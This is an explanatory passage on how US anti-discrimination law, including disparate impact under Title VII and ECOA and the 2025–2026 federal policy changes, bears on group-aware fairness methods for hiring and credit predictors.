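US law distinguishes between *disparate treatment*, which means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, and *disparate impact*, which means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. In employment, both come from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991.

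A disparate-impact case has three steps. Suppose the positive label in the worked data means good job performance. An applicant from B could first show that the employer's rule selects 60% of A and 30% of B. The employer would then have to show that the rule is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and could point out that the score predicts performance. The applicant could still win by identifying an alternative that has a smaller disparity and serves the employer equally well, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

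A constrained learner searches systematically for such alternatives. In the worked data it finds none that are equally accurate, because any reduction in the gap lowers accuracy. With more features, several predictors may be about equally accurate but have different gaps.

Group-specific rules carry the clearest risk of disparate treatment. A rejected high scorer from A could object that the employer would have accepted an identical applicant from B. The 1991 amendments also forbid employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cutoffs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If the score comes from such a test, the ban seems to cover both group thresholds and a repair that lowers A's scores before the predictor receives them. Calmon and colleagues acknowledge that a model using the group "may qualify as disparate treatment", but defend it as a way to reduce disparate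 impact.

Altering the labels of past records is less direct, since it doesn't change any current applicant's score. It could still be evidence of intent, especially if the employer changed accurate labels according to race. Reweighting leaves the records accurate, but its weights also differ by group.

### Federal changes since 2025

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. In the main legal argument on employment, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. In its view, disparate impact is constitutional only as a way to uncover practices likely to involve intentional discrimination.

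That reading makes all three steps harder for applicants. They must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity. Aptitude tests and similar requirements are presumed to be job-related, and the employer needs only a reasonable business purpose. Any alternative must be equally effective, taking cost into account, so a less accurate predictor would not qualify. Under the opinion, majority groups can also bring disparate-impact claims, so a repair that overcorrects, as the weights for a fair predictor did with a randomizing learner, could create a new legal risk.

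The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, voted on 30 June 2026 to rescind its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Under its enforcement plan, the commission now prioritizes disparate treatment, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action*. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that the commission also planned to rescind interpretive parts of the guidelines on employee selection, the source of the four-fifths rule. The official agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

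These steps don't repeal the statute. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* describes the opinion and the June vote as not binding, and applicants can still sue. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, by former EEOC chair Burrows (2026), defends disparate impact as one of the few existing checks on automated hiring. Burrows argues that whether a screening device measures what the job requires is the right test for any such device, and that disparate impact applies it.

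The change has gone further in credit, where the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule on 22 April 2026, effective from 21 July, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the proposal, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the rule also restricts special-purpose credit programs, through which lenders can serve disadvantaged groups.

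Disparate impact was easier to remove from credit law because its main written basis there, unlike in employment law, was a regulation. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* recounts that the regulation had relied on the act's legislative history since 1977. Courts may still reject the CFPB's new reading of the act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and that some state laws recognize disparate impact for other loans.

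The credit regulation generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, with exceptions that include mortgages and a lender's tests of its own compliance. Many lenders therefore lack the group labels they would need to repair data or constrain training.

### Group-aware training with a group-blind predictor

Reweighting, relabelling and many training constraints can produce a predictor that does not take group membership as an input, though it is usually somewhat less accurate. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether using group membership only in training counts as disparate treatment.

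One argument for such training is that the predictor treats applicants with the same features alike, whatever their group. Another is that constraining a predictor before anyone applies is closer to designing a test than to discarding its results, a distinction the Supreme Court drew in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The Court ruled against New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. (The 118 exam results used to compare fairness methods come from this case.) The majority held that an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise face disparate-impact liability before it takes such a step. But it added that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

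The statute also gives employers a reason to look for less discriminatory alternatives, which they can find only by comparing groups. Even the Office of Legal Counsel keeps the search for alternatives as a step of the test. The EEOC has withdrawn its affirmative action guidelines, but J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court decisions allowing some voluntary plans still stand.

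The opposing argument is about purpose. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, an act that is neutral on its face is still intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. The opinion doesn't discuss machine learning, but a parity constraint fits that description well because its stated aim is to bring the groups' selection rates together. In the worked data, that means penalizing the acceptance of people from A.

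The predictor may also depend on race indirectly, since the optimal group-blind rule for demographic parity sets a higher threshold for people whose features are typical of group A. Opponents can fairly call this treatment by estimated race.

Former federal equal-employment officials object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and ignores how the majority resolved the conflict between the two rules, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. The opinion also cites, for its claim about neutral acts, a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case about a selective school in Virginia. The appeals court in that case had upheld an admissions policy that did not use applicants' race. The opinion has more recent support in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited liability for discriminatory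 voting maps to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

None of these cases involved a trained predictor, so they do not settle the question. The case for group-aware training seems strongest when a developer corrects labels shown to be wrong, or chooses the predictor with the smallest gap between groups from several that are equally accurate. Both choices have a justification besides the group totals. The case is weakest when a developer gives up accuracy to impose exact parity on labels believed to be accurate. A plaintiff's best evidence of that constraint's purpose would be the same documents an auditor would use to confirm it.
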